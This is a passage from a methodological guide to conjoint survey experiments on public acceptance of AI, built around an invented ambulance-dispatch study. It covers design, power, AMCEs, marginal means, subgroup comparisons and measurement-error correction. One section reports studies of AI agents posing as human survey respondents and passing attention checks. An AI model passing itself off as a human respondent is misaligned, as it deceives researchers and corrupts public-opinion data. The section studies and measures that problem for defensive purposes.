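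These results come from studies of candidates and hotel rooms, which people have judged before. Few respondents have thought about how an ambulance service should use AI, and Bansak and colleagues warn that unfamiliar subjects may be harder. Brauner's software allows at most six attributes, on the grounds that fatigue rises sharply beyond that. Six seems the safer limit for AI uses until someone tests longer tables with them. The invented ambulance study has three attributes, or five with an error rate and a cost, so eight pairs should be manageable.

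### Random profiles or a short fixed list

The researcher can choose a short list of profiles in advance and show it to everybody, as marketing researchers traditionally did, instead of drawing profiles at random. This lets the researcher polish every profile and leave out odd ones, which, according to *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, might confuse or frustrate respondents and make them take the survey less seriously. Because everyone judges the same profiles, the researcher can also estimate each person's preferences separately and sort people into groups.

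The drawback is that attributes can be correlated in a short list of versions, as in the tax-fraud study. Kieslich and colleagues described their system by seven principles that it either met or did not, which allows 2⁷ = 128 versions, and they used eight. Each version appeared on a card with a green tick or a red cross beside every principle, and 1,099 people rated how much they liked it from 1 to 7.

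The researchers then ran a regression for each respondent and averaged the results. Meeting the accountability principle raised the rating by 0.80, explainability by 0.57, and accuracy, fairness, security and privacy by between 0.64 and 0.66 each. The seventh principle, machine autonomy, which the cards described as the absence of human supervision, raised it by 0.32. Kieslich and colleagues interpreted this as a slight average preference for detecting tax fraud without human supervision, perhaps because people see a machine as less biased than an official.

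The table below shows why that reading is unreliable. A plus means the card met the principle. The "product" column multiplies the signs for explainability and accountability, so it is a plus when they match and a minus when they differ. The last two columns give the average ratings of two groups that the researchers identified.

| Card | Explainability | Accountability | Product | No human supervision | "Ethically Concerned" | "Human in the Loop" |
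|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | − | − | 2.28 | 4.19 |
| B | + | + | + | + | 2.17 | 3.14 |
| C | − | − | + | + | 2.03 | 3.01 |
| D | + | + | + | + | 6.34 | 2.82 |
| E | − | − | + | + | 1.96 | 3.32 |
| F | + | − | − | − | 2.14 | 3.87 |
| G | − | + | − | − | 1.97 | 4.56 |
| H | − | + | − | − | 1.91 | 3.79 |

Because the product column and the supervision column are identical, the researcher uses the same calculation to estimate the effect of removing supervision and to test whether explainability and accountability raise ratings more together than separately. In both cases, the researcher subtracts the average rating of cards A, F, G and H from the average rating of cards B, C, D and E. Suppose people did not care about supervision but gave an extra 0.64 points to any system that both explained its decisions and had an authority that took responsibility for them. Cards B and D would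 gain 0.64 points each, the average of the four cards without supervision would rise by 0.32, and the researcher would report the same preference for machine autonomy.

Multiplying the fairness column by the privacy column, or the security column by the accuracy column, also gives the supervision column. The estimate of 0.32 therefore combines the effect of supervision with three interactions, and no analysis of these eight cards can separate them.

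The problem seems to affect the study's published ratings. The largest group, 345 people labelled "Ethically Concerned", gave seven of the cards between 1.91 and 2.28 and gave card D, which met all seven principles, 6.34. On average, this group rated cards without supervision 1.05 points higher than cards with it, which implies that it preferred unsupervised systems. Almost all of that difference comes from card D, which lacked supervision. When card D is excluded, cards without supervision averaged 2.05 and cards with it averaged 2.08.

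These people seem to have wanted a system that met every principle. Card D had a green tick beside the line saying that no human supervises, so a respondent looking for a full column of ticks would have found one there. The regression assumes instead that each principle adds a fixed amount to the rating. For this group, that implies a rating of about −1.1 for a card that met none of the principles, on a scale that starts at 1. The regression estimated eight numbers (seven effects and a starting level) from each person's eight ratings, so it matched their answers exactly and the misfit could not be detected.

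The ratings from the 154 people in the "Human in the Loop" group are easier to interpret. This group gave card D its lowest rating, 2.82, although the card met all six of the other principles. Some Germans clearly objected to unsupervised tax investigations, but the average of 0.32 does not show this.

Adding eight cards, each reversing every sign on an existing card, would have fixed the main problem. Explainability and accountability would both flip, so their product would stay the same while supervision changed sign, and supervision would no longer match the product. The three products would still match one another, though, so the researcher could not tell which pair of principles was interacting. Drawing cards at random from all 128 would also make it possible to separate those interactions. If the same respondents each rated eight cards, every card would get about 69 ratings, but estimating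 each person's preferences separately would become much harder.

The invented ambulance study could have the same problem. A standard short list for three attributes with three levels each has nine profiles, in which the levels of oversight and stakes determine the level of distance. If approval mattered more when a patient could die, that interaction would show up partly as an effect of distance. The full set has only 27 profiles, so there is little reason to use the short list.

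### How many people

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If 1,000 people each make eight forced choices between two ambulance profiles, they judge 1,000 × 8 × 2 = 16,000 profiles. Exactly half of these are chosen, so the variance of the outcome (chosen or not) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Each of the three levels of oversight appears in about 16,000 ÷ 3 = 5,333 profiles. The main effect of approval is the share of approved profiles that won minus the share of unchecked profiles that won. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances, so

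standard error of a main effect = √(0.25/5,333 + 0.25/5,333) ≈ 0.010.

An interaction compares two such differences, for example the effect of approval when a patient could die minus its effect when a patient could only suffer discomfort. This takes four groups of profiles. Each is one of nine combinations of oversight and stakes, so it contains about 16,000 ÷ 9 = 1,778 profiles, and

standard error of an interaction = √(4 × 0.25/1,778) ≈ 0.024.

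The interaction's standard error is about 2.4 times the main effect's because the interaction uses more groups and each is smaller. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 15 highly cited forced-choice experiments in which the median effect was 0.05. A main effect of that size is five standard errors from zero, so the study would almost certainly detect it. An interaction of 0.05 is only about two standard errors from zero, and the study would find it statistically significant little more than half the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 1,760 people, and an interaction half as large would need about 7,000.

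Dropping profiles makes the estimate of the interaction less precise. If the researcher removes the six implausible ambulance profiles and draws evenly from the other 21, discomfort appears only with forecasting. A fair comparison between discomfort and death can then use only the forecasting profiles, with about 762 in each group, and the standard error of the interaction rises to 0.036.

These formulas treat all 16,000 outcomes as independent, but one profile in a pair wins only if the other loses, and one person's eight choices reflect the same tastes. The dependence within pairs matters little when effects are small and the levels vary independently. Differences between people matter more. If the effect of approval varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the average effect rises from about 0.010 to 0.012. Asking 500 people to judge sixteen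 pairs each would give the same number of profiles but a standard error of 0.013, because asking each person more questions does not average out differences between people.

A simulation can check the calculation before the researcher pays any respondents. The computer generates 1,000 simulated respondents with different preferences, draws eight random pairs for each, and simulates their choices with some random error. The researcher analyses these choices as planned for the real data, treating each person's answers as a cluster, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The share of repetitions that detect the interaction estimates the chance that the real study would detect it if the assumptions were right. It is sensible to try several effect sizes and several levels of disagreement between respondents, since nobody knows the true values in advance.

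### Whose judgments count

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Opt-in panels consist of people who sign up to answer surveys, usually for money. Random assignment allows a fair comparison in both, but the average effect can differ if the respondents differ. In the tax-fraud study, the "Human in the Loop" group was older on average (49.5 years) than the group most concerned with fairness and accuracy (40.5 years) and had less education. An opt-in panel with too few older, less educated people would probably understate how much the public cares about human oversight. Weighting can correct for age and education, but not for whatever else leads people to sign up.

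Kieslich and colleagues drew a random sample from a German research institute's panel of adults who use the internet at least occasionally. This sample represents Germans in general better than a pool of volunteers would, but it leaves out people who never go online, whose views on AI may well differ.

Most people in a sample of the general public are not subject to the system they are judging. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that people who are may want different things from it. They expect students facing an admissions algorithm to care most about accuracy and fairness, and jobseekers categorised by an algorithm to care more about safety or human responsibility. They inferred this from the groups' typical ages and education and did not survey either population.

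The people subject to an ambulance service's decisions are callers and patients. Telling respondents to imagine that they have just dialled the emergency number is cheap, but it measures how they imagine being a patient. Recruiting recent callers costs much more. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents had called an ambulance in the past year, the main effects estimated from their answers would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the study could detect only a large difference between them and everyone else. A researcher who wants to compare recent callers with other respondents should recruit extra callers from the start.

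Some respondents do not read the questions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman blames careless people for most bad survey data. Surveys of Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor answers found that the workers behind them were probably human. Careless clicking adds random response error, which shrinks the estimated effects.

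Researchers usually screen out inattentive respondents with an attention check, a question that anyone who reads it will get right. It should come before the first profile. If it comes afterwards, the profiles may influence who fails it, and removing those people can undo the balance that random assignment created.

### Survey answers from AI agents

Attention checks no longer show that a respondent is human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded the standard quality checks. Even small models can pass some of these checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three freely available models on a single machine and had them complete a test survey 600 times. The models passed the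 attention checks on both pages of questions in every run. The code behind the web page made this easier by listing each question's type and possible answers, and real surveys may include less of this information.

An agent that can complete a survey still has to get onto a panel and stay there unnoticed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate their case and mix up different risks. Of those who replied, one works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the best count available supports the reply. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a preregistered study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The study detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of Mechanical Turk responses and in 1 per cent or fewer everywhere else, and most of them looked more like old-fashioned bots than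 language models. Pinzón, an outside expert quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), saw a wider problem in coordinated fraud by humans, some of whom use language models to write their answers.

These counts include only the agents that the researchers caught. Their main test, an automated check of the respondent's computing environment, separated agents from people perfectly in a pilot, but a better-disguised agent could still pass as a person. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that CloudResearch, which runs survey panels, has detected some autonomous agents on its platforms after previously finding none.

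Detecting AI agents from their answers alone is difficult. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) compared three ways of using AI. Detectors could identify answers that a model had written in full and could partly identify answers that it had revised, but they did little better than chance when an agent completed the whole survey. A method that looked for four behavioural cues across a respondent's answers raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random human, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.75, a researcher who excluded every suspicious respondent would lose many real people. Detection is harder still in conjoint experiments, because the answers are mostly clicks rather than prose.

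Respondents who click at random pull every estimated effect in a conjoint experiment towards zero, but AI agents may distort the results differently because a language model may have consistent preferences of its own. In an invented example, approval by a supervisor raises the chance of being chosen by 0.08 among humans and 0.25 among agents. If 1 per cent of respondents are agents, the estimate is still 0.08 after rounding. If 16 per cent are, it rises to 0.11, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Choosing the panel carefully is therefore a better protection than adding attention checks.

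### Language models as substitute respondents

Some researchers have proposed using language models as respondents on purpose, since they are cheap and do not get tired. Hung and colleagues tested this on six published conjoint studies, with 13 experimental set-ups on subjects such as immigration, housing and candidates for office. For each human respondent, they gave five models the person's demographic details and the same profiles, and asked each model to choose.

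All five reproduced how often each level of each attribute appeared in the profiles people chose, but this is an easy test. If an attribute has two levels and an effect of 0.05, the favoured level will appear in 52.5 per cent of the chosen profiles, compared with 50 per cent if people chose at random. On the distance measure that Hung and colleagues used, the gap between the two is about 0.02, and they counted anything safely below 0.3 as a match.

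The models did worse on the harder tests. They often got the direction of an effect right, but their average error was frequently more than 0.05, as large as a typical effect among human respondents. None of the models reliably predicted individual people's choices. Switching models often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would, while changing the randomness setting made little difference.

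Hung and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what these models can do, because the published studies may have been in the training data. They also chose cheap models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models might do better, but a researcher would have to show this by comparing their answers with people's answers to the same kind of question, and none of the six studies was about AI. Until someone does, a model's preference for human oversight is weak evidence that the public shares it.

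Language models can still be useful before the survey starts. A researcher can have a few hundred simulated respondents complete the ambulance survey to check that the computer draws the profiles correctly and records every answer, and that the analysis code runs. A model might also flag an ambiguous sentence. It is less likely to detect that the stakes sentence bores people by the fifth screen, so the study still needs a pilot with humans.

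## Estimating the effect of each attribute

Suppose 1,000 people have completed the invented ambulance survey, each making eight choices between two profiles. Respondents chose 62 per cent of the profiles in which a supervisor must approve each piece of the AI's work, 51 per cent of those in which a supervisor reviews a sample afterwards, and 37 per cent of those in which nobody checks the work. Estimating the effect of oversight takes little more than subtracting these percentages. Researchers make most of their mistakes later, when they describe the differences in words.

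### Marginal means and AMCEs

The marginal mean of a level is the average outcome over all the profiles that carry it. In a forced choice, that is the share of those profiles that respondents chose. To write this as a formula, let Yᵢ(a, b; p) be 1 if respondent i chooses a profile with oversight level a and other attributes b over a rival profile p, and 0 otherwise. Then

MM(a) = E[Yᵢ(a, b; p)],

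where E is the average over respondents, over the possible combinations of distance and stakes, and over the possible rivals. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of level a against a reference level r is

AMCE(a, r) = E[Yᵢ(a, b; p) − Yᵢ(r, b; p)] = MM(a) − MM(r).

Nobody judges the same pair with both levels of oversight, so the difference inside the brackets cannot be observed for any one person. Because the levels are randomly assigned, the difference between two marginal means estimates the average of that difference. With "no check" as the reference level, the AMCE is 0.62 − 0.37 = 0.25 for approval and 0.51 − 0.37 = 0.14 for sample review.

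The next table shows where the invented marginal means come from. Each row gives the share of pairs that a profile wins against rivals at each level of oversight.

| Oversight in the profile | Against approval | Against sample review | Against no check | Marginal mean | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | 50% | 63% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Sample review afterwards | 37% | 50% | 66% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
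| No check | 27% | 34% | 50% | 0.37 | reference |

When both profiles have the same oversight, exactly one of them wins, so the win rate is 50 per cent. The three levels are equally common among rival profiles, so each marginal mean is the plain average of its row. The three marginal means average 0.50, as they must in a forced choice.

An AMCE of 0.25 means that changing a profile from no check to approval, with its other attributes and its rival unchanged, raises the profile's chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points on average. It is not the share of contests in which approval beats no check, which is 73 per cent in this example, or the margin by which approval wins. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) report in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* that some applied work has confused these quantities.

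### The regression and its standard errors

Researchers usually estimate all the AMCEs at once with a linear regression that has one row per profile and a column of zeros and ones for every level except the references:

chosen = β₀ + β₁·sample review + β₂·approval + β₃·ranks calls + β₄·picks ambulances + β₅·injury + β₆·death + error.

Here β₁ is about 0.14 and β₂ about 0.25. The constant β₀ is the predicted share for a profile with every attribute at its reference level, in this case an unchecked forecast that risks only discomfort.

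Because the computer draws the attributes independently, each coefficient estimates a difference between two averages whether or not the effects add up. The estimates therefore don't depend on each attribute adding a fixed amount, which the equation appears to assume and which proved false in the German tax-fraud study. If the researcher drops the six implausible ambulance profiles, stakes and distance become correlated and this is no longer guaranteed. The regression then needs extra terms for the combinations of stakes and distance, and the researcher has to average the resulting coefficients with suitable weights.

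Because the 16,000 rows are not independent, researchers cluster the standard errors by respondent. The clustered formula adds up each person's contributions to the estimate and measures how much these totals vary between people, so it allows for any pattern of similarity within one person's answers.

How much clustering matters depends on the task. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, found that clustering raised standard errors by about 5 per cent in ordinary forced choices. When respondents ranked six profiles at a time, it raised them by 78 per cent, because each ranking becomes 15 pairwise comparisons that all depend on the same six ranks. In the ambulance study, the standard error of 0.012 calculated earlier, which allows for disagreement between people, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.27 for the effect of approval.

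In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) object to giving each profile its own row. They argue that once the chosen profile is recorded, a row for the rejected one adds no information, and clustering only repairs a problem the researcher created. They recommend one row per choice, with the two levels of oversight recorded as a pair ("approval, no check"). This directly gives the win rates in the middle columns of the table, which are often easier to explain to the public than an AMCE.

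### A positive effect without a majority

It is tempting to read a positive AMCE as "most people prefer oversight". Suppose, for simplicity, that profiles have only two levels of oversight, approval and no check. Forty per cent of respondents always choose the approved system. The other 60 per cent slightly prefer a system that nobody checks, perhaps because they expect it to be faster, but they look at oversight only to break ties. Ties occur in a third of pairs. In the other two thirds they decide on distance and stakes, and pick the approved system half the time. In pairs that differ in oversight, the approved system wins

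0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0) = 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60,

or 60 per cent of the time. Its AMCE is 0.10, because half of all pairs do not differ in oversight. Yet 60 per cent of respondents would rather have no check if everything else were equal.

In 2022, Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik made this the centre of a general criticism of how political scientists interpret conjoint experiments. *Discussion*, Imai's 2020 conference slides on the dispute, reproduces their example of five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each American party. Three voters rank the Republican man first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Democratic woman. They put party first but prefer the man within each party. The other two rank both women above both men. So a majority prefers men, other things being equal, yet the AMCE of being male is −1/15.

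The first three voters each rank men one place higher than women on average (second against third), and the other two each rank women two places higher. That puts men ahead by three places in total and women by four, so women come out ahead overall. The AMCE depends on the strength of people's preferences as well as their direction, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

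In their reply, Bansak and colleagues accept the arithmetic but defend the use of the AMCE. Most voters are right-handed and might, other things being equal, prefer a right-handed candidate. That majority could be very large without deciding any election, because candidates also differ in party, experience and policy. The AMCE for handedness would be close to zero, a sensible result for predicting votes. Bansak and colleagues prove that the AMCE equals an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, whatever the structure of voters' preferences, provided that the respondents and profiles resemble the voters and candidates of interest. Of the 82 articles on voting that they reviewed, 87 per cent studied vote shares or the individual choices that make them up.

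Imai concluded that both sides described the AMCE correctly and disagreed only about which quantity suits the question. The vote-share defence is weaker for the acceptability of AI than for elections, because the public does not vote on dispatch software. A regulator who reads that "the public wants human approval" will probably think that most people want it. The invented survey above could not support that claim, and Bansak and colleagues say that a conjoint experiment of ordinary size cannot estimate the share of people who prefer a given level, because each person makes too few choices.

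A simple alternative is to end the survey with one pair that differs only in oversight and ask respondents how much the difference matters to them. The answers would show how many people want approval and whether they care about it more than they care about handedness.

### Large effects from wide ranges

Suppose the ambulance profiles also state how often the AI is wrong before anyone checks, and that each extra error per 100 cases lowers a profile's chance of being chosen by 0.05. If the two levels are 2 and 5 errors, the effect of accuracy is 0.15, below the 0.25 for approval. If the levels are 1 and 10 errors, it is 0.45. The respondents are the same, so the estimates differ only because the researcher chose different levels.

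So "oversight matters more than accuracy" is incomplete without the range of levels tested for each attribute. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025), the protocol for a British conjoint experiment, points to a disagreement that differences in range may explain. Horvath and colleagues found that accuracy had the largest effect on which permit-processing system people chose, while Ploug and colleagues, who studied medical diagnosis, found that human involvement and explainability mattered most. Ploug and colleagues described accuracy only as equal to a physician's judgment, somewhat better or significantly better, so respondents may have pictured small differences.

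Oversight also has a range, and the levels in the ambulance table cover nearly all of it, from no checking to approval of every output. Compared with review of a sample, approval of every output has an effect of only 0.11. A researcher who compares an accurate system with a careless one, but compares only two fairly similar review procedures, will find that accuracy matters more than oversight because of the levels chosen.

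One remedy is to take the levels from systems that exist or that a service might plausibly buy. Another is to state which two levels are being compared when reporting an effect. In the invented survey, for example, moving from no check to approval of each output raised a system's chance of being chosen by as much as cutting its errors from 10 to 5 in 100.

### The mix of the other attributes

The AMCE of 0.25 for approval is also an average over stakes. Suppose that approval is worth 0.10 when an error causes discomfort, 0.25 when it causes lasting injury and 0.40 when it causes death (whether such differences are real needs a test of its own). The survey showed the three results equally often, so the average is 0.25. If 80 per cent of the AI's tasks in a working service risked only discomfort, 15 per cent injury and 5 per cent death, the average would be

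0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.14.

Both figures are correct, but they describe different mixes of AI systems. The mix would not matter if approval had the same effect at all three levels of stakes.

Most researchers use the even mix, in which every level of an attribute has the same chance of appearing, without comment. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. They found that 88 per cent of the articles used the even mix, and fewer than 4 per cent of studies gave a theoretical reason for their mix.

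De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each compared ten pairs of candidates for president or Congress, described by 13 attributes. In the original analysis, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. But the even mix of attributes had produced many candidates unlike any real politician. When the reanalysis weighted the profiles to match the members of the 115th Congress, Republican women had a disadvantage and Democratic women an advantage. For presidential candidates the weighting changed little, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

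A researcher can build the real mix of profiles into the survey by drawing common profiles more often. Bansak and colleagues did something like this in their experiment on Democratic candidates, where straight candidates were four times as common as gay ones. Alternatively, the researcher can draw the levels evenly, estimate the effect at each level of stakes, and then weight the estimates to match the real mix.

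In the ambulance study, drawing the stakes in the proportions 80, 15 and 5 would give the overall effect of approval a standard error of about 0.010. But only about 270 profiles at each level of oversight would mention a death, so the standard error of the effect in those cases would be 0.043. With even draws, the standard error is about 0.014 for the average weighted to those proportions and 0.017 for the effect at each level of stakes. Even draws seem better here, since the fatal cases are the ones people argue about. In a forced choice, both profiles in a pair come from the even mix, so the weights have to cover both.

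Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to draw all levels with equal probability because there are no sensible data on how the features of predictive tools in social care occur together. A researcher without such data can still report the AMCE under two or three mixes of levels, so that readers can see how much it changes.

### Comparing groups of respondents

Researchers often want to compare groups, for example to learn whether older people care more about human oversight than younger people. Comparing the AMCEs estimated in each group can mislead, as *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2020) showed. The sign, size and statistical significance of the difference between groups can all depend on an arbitrary choice of reference level, according to *When Subgroup Comparisons Mislead*, a summary of the argument.

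Here are invented marginal means for two age groups.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Sample review | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Approval | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| AMCE of approval against no check | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| AMCE of approval against sample review | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Younger people seem to care more about approval when the reference level is no check, but older people seem to care more when it is sample review. The marginal means show that the two groups choose approved systems equally often but differ in how they view the alternatives. Younger people find a sample review nearly as good as approval, while older people find it little better than no check.

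To find out whether one group is more willing to accept AI than another, a study has to ask a yes-or-no question about each profile, because marginal means in a forced choice average 0.50 in every group. If older people accept 50, 40 and 30 per cent of systems at the three levels of oversight, and younger people accept 80, 70 and 60 per cent, the AMCEs are the same in both groups. Only the marginal means show the 30-point gap.

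Whichever measure the researcher uses, the difference between groups does not show what causes it, because the experiment randomly assigns profiles but not respondents' characteristics, such as age. Bansak and colleagues make this point about their candidate experiment, in which favouring government healthcare for all raised a candidate's support by 19 percentage points among Democrats and had no such effect among Republicans. Democrats and Republicans differ in many ways, and any of these could have produced the gap.

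### Correcting for inconsistent answers

People sometimes choose a profile they don't prefer because they misread a row, lose patience or click the wrong button. To measure how often this happens, Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies with 3,289 new respondents. Each person did five tasks, then repeated the first with the left and right profiles swapped. Between 73 and 81 per cent made the same choice both times, depending on the study, with an average of 77 per cent. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. None of the 9,472 people in all their surveys reported noticing the repeated question.

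Their correction starts from the chance τ that a respondent reports the opposite of what they prefer. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

R = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ).

Solving for τ gives

τ = (1 − √(2R − 1)) / 2.

If R is 0.75, τ is about 0.15. Errors of this kind do not cancel out. If a share m of people truly prefer a profile, the share who choose it is m(1 − τ) + (1 − m)τ, which is always closer to one half than m is. Taking the difference between two such shares shows that the observed AMCE is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2τ. The corrected estimates are therefore

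AMCE* = AMCE / (1 − 2τ) and MM* = (MM − τ) / (1 − 2τ).

When R is 0.75, 1 − 2τ is 0.71. The AMCE of approval rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and that of sample review from 0.14 to 0.20. The marginal mean of approval rises from 0.62 to 0.67. At the average agreement of 77 per cent, the AMCE of approval would be 0.34.

For the sample as a whole, the correction multiplies every AMCE by the same number, so it cannot change the order of the attributes or turn a true zero into an effect. The standard errors grow in proportion, and slightly more because τ is itself an estimate.

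Correcting for inconsistent answers can change comparisons between groups, because some groups answer more consistently than others. Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among younger, non-white and male respondents. In a hypothetical example, the observed effect of approval is 0.27 among older people, who repeat 85 per cent of their choices, and 0.22 among younger people, who repeat 70 per cent. After correction the effects are 0.32 and 0.35, so the younger group has the larger effect. Among 1,870 differences between groups in the eight studies, the correction enlarged 82 per cent, shrank 12 per cent and reversed 5 per cent. One published difference between men and women, in how they responded to immigrants' previous unauthorised entry into the country, fell from 0.04 to 0.005.

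The method assumes that everyone has a definite preference in every pair, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar subject such as dispatch software. Suppose half of respondents always choose the approved system and the other half don't mind, so they pick at random. The first half always repeat their choices and the second half do so half the time by chance, so 75 per cent of repeated choices agree. The approved system also wins 75 per cent of the time in pairs that differ only in oversight. The correction would raise this second figure to 85 per cent because it treats the indifferent people's random choices as mistakes. If those people would also pick at random outside the survey, the uncorrected figure is right.

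An extra task adds little to a survey, so the ambulance study should include one and report both versions of each estimate. For surveys without a repeated task, Clayton and colleagues use the fact that randomly drawn pairs of tasks differ in varying numbers of attributes. A researcher can plot how often people's choices agree against the number of differences and extend the line to zero differences. In the eight studies, this estimate came close to the agreement they measured directly. The formulas apply only to choices between two profiles. Ratings need a different correction, which this work doesn't provide.

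### Many effects, many tests

An effect counts as statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if chance alone would produce one as large in fewer than 5 per cent of surveys. The ambulance study tests six AMCEs, two for each attribute. If all six were really zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. The eight studies that Clayton and colleagues repeated contain 170 AMCEs, about 21 each. The chance with 21 tests would be 66 per cent. These figures are rough, because effects estimated from the same respondents against the same reference level are not independent. Comparing groups adds many more tests.

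The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, an effect must have a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large) below 0.0083 to count as significant. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it can miss small real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni and limits the average proportion of false findings among all findings. Suppose the six p-values are 0.0001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The researcher compares the smallest with 1 × 0.05/6, the next with 2 × 0.05/6, and so on. The fourth p-value is the largest to pass, since 0.021 is below 0.033 but 0.045 is above 0.042. Four effects therefore count as significant, compared with two under Bonferroni and five without correction.

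Neither correction would change the result for approval, which has an effect of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.012. The corrections matter for small effects, and most of all for a difference between groups that the researcher found by trying several ways of dividing the respondents. Bansak and colleagues recommend registering the analysis plan in advance, so that readers know which tests the researcher intended.

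Bogiatzis-Gibbons instead plans to report every estimate with its uncertainty, under several models, without making a yes-or-no decision about any of them. He argues that this removes the need to worry about multiple comparisons. That works for someone who reads all the results carefully, but a journalist who picks the most striking of forty estimates will make the same error as a researcher who does. In the ambulance study, it would be reasonable to register the two oversight effects as the main tests and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the rest.

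### How many errors a supervisor is worth

A service that must choose between paying for supervisors and paying for better software needs to know how many extra errors people would accept in order to have a supervisor. Dividing one AMCE by another gives a first estimate. If a supervisor's approval raises acceptability by 0.25 and each extra error per 100 lowers it by 0.05, approval is worth five extra errors per 100. This assumes that each extra error lowers acceptability by the same amount, and both AMCEs are averages over the mix of profiles the survey used.

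Economists and marketing researchers usually estimate such rates with a random utility model. Each profile has a value V, which the model adds up from its attributes, and the chance that a respondent prefers profile 1 to profile 2 is

P = exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)).

Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for approval and −0.2 for each extra error per 100. If two profiles are otherwise identical, respondents choose the one with approval with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent. If that profile also has five more errors per 100 before anyone checks, the two profiles have equal value and each is chosen half the time. Approval therefore offsets 1.0/0.2 = 5 extra errors per 100.

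This simple version, the multinomial logit, assumes that everyone has the same preferences apart from random noise. A mixed logit lets the coefficients vary from person to person and estimates their average, their spread and the correlations between them. The spread matters a good deal for policy. If half the public would accept ten extra errors per 100 to have a supervisor and the other half would accept none, the average of five would misrepresent both groups.

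However, the researcher has to assume a shape for the distribution of preferences, which the AMCE does not require. A normal distribution, for instance, implies that some people's coefficient for errors is close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an implausibly large rate of exchange. Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore also fits one model in which everybody prefers fewer errors to some degree, and another that estimates the rate directly. He will report the results of all the models, including those that fit worse.

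In his experiment, British adults choose between tools that help social workers decide which reports about children to investigate. Two attributes describe a tool's accuracy: how many fewer children at risk it misses, and how many fewer safe children it sends for investigation. A rate of exchange between them would show how many needless investigations people would accept to find one more child in danger.

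The budget allows about 2,200 respondents, enough to detect an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.03, or 0.039 after allowing for inconsistent answers. The ambulance study could likewise split its errors into ambulances that arrive too late and ambulances that nobody needed.

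## Testing whether oversight matters more when stakes or error rates rise

In the invented ambulance survey, a supervisor's approval has an average effect of 0.25, but that average cannot show whether people want a supervisor mainly when a mistake could kill someone or mainly when the AI is often wrong. An average can even make an influential attribute look irrelevant. If approval raised a system's chance of winning by 0.15 when a patient could die, but lowered it by 0.15 when the worst outcome was discomfort because callers would rather not wait for a supervisor, the two effects would average to zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) makes the general point that a narrow confidence interval around zero shows only that an attribute's average effect is weak.

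Earlier studies had shown that many African voters favour candidates from their own ethnic group. When Carlson asked 547 Ugandan villagers to choose between imaginary presidential candidates, they tended to favour candidates from their own group only if those candidates also had a good record, a pattern that an average would hide. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* (Egami and Imai, 2019) reanalysed the experiment.

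### Approval at three levels of stakes

Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Suppose respondents in the ambulance survey chose profiles at these rates, which fit the invented averages used so far.

| Oversight | Discomfort | Lasting injury | Death | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Sample review afterwards | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
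| No check | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Compared with no check, approval is worth 0.64 − 0.54 = 0.10 when an error causes discomfort and 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 when it causes death. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

(0.60 − 0.20) − (0.64 − 0.54) = 0.30.

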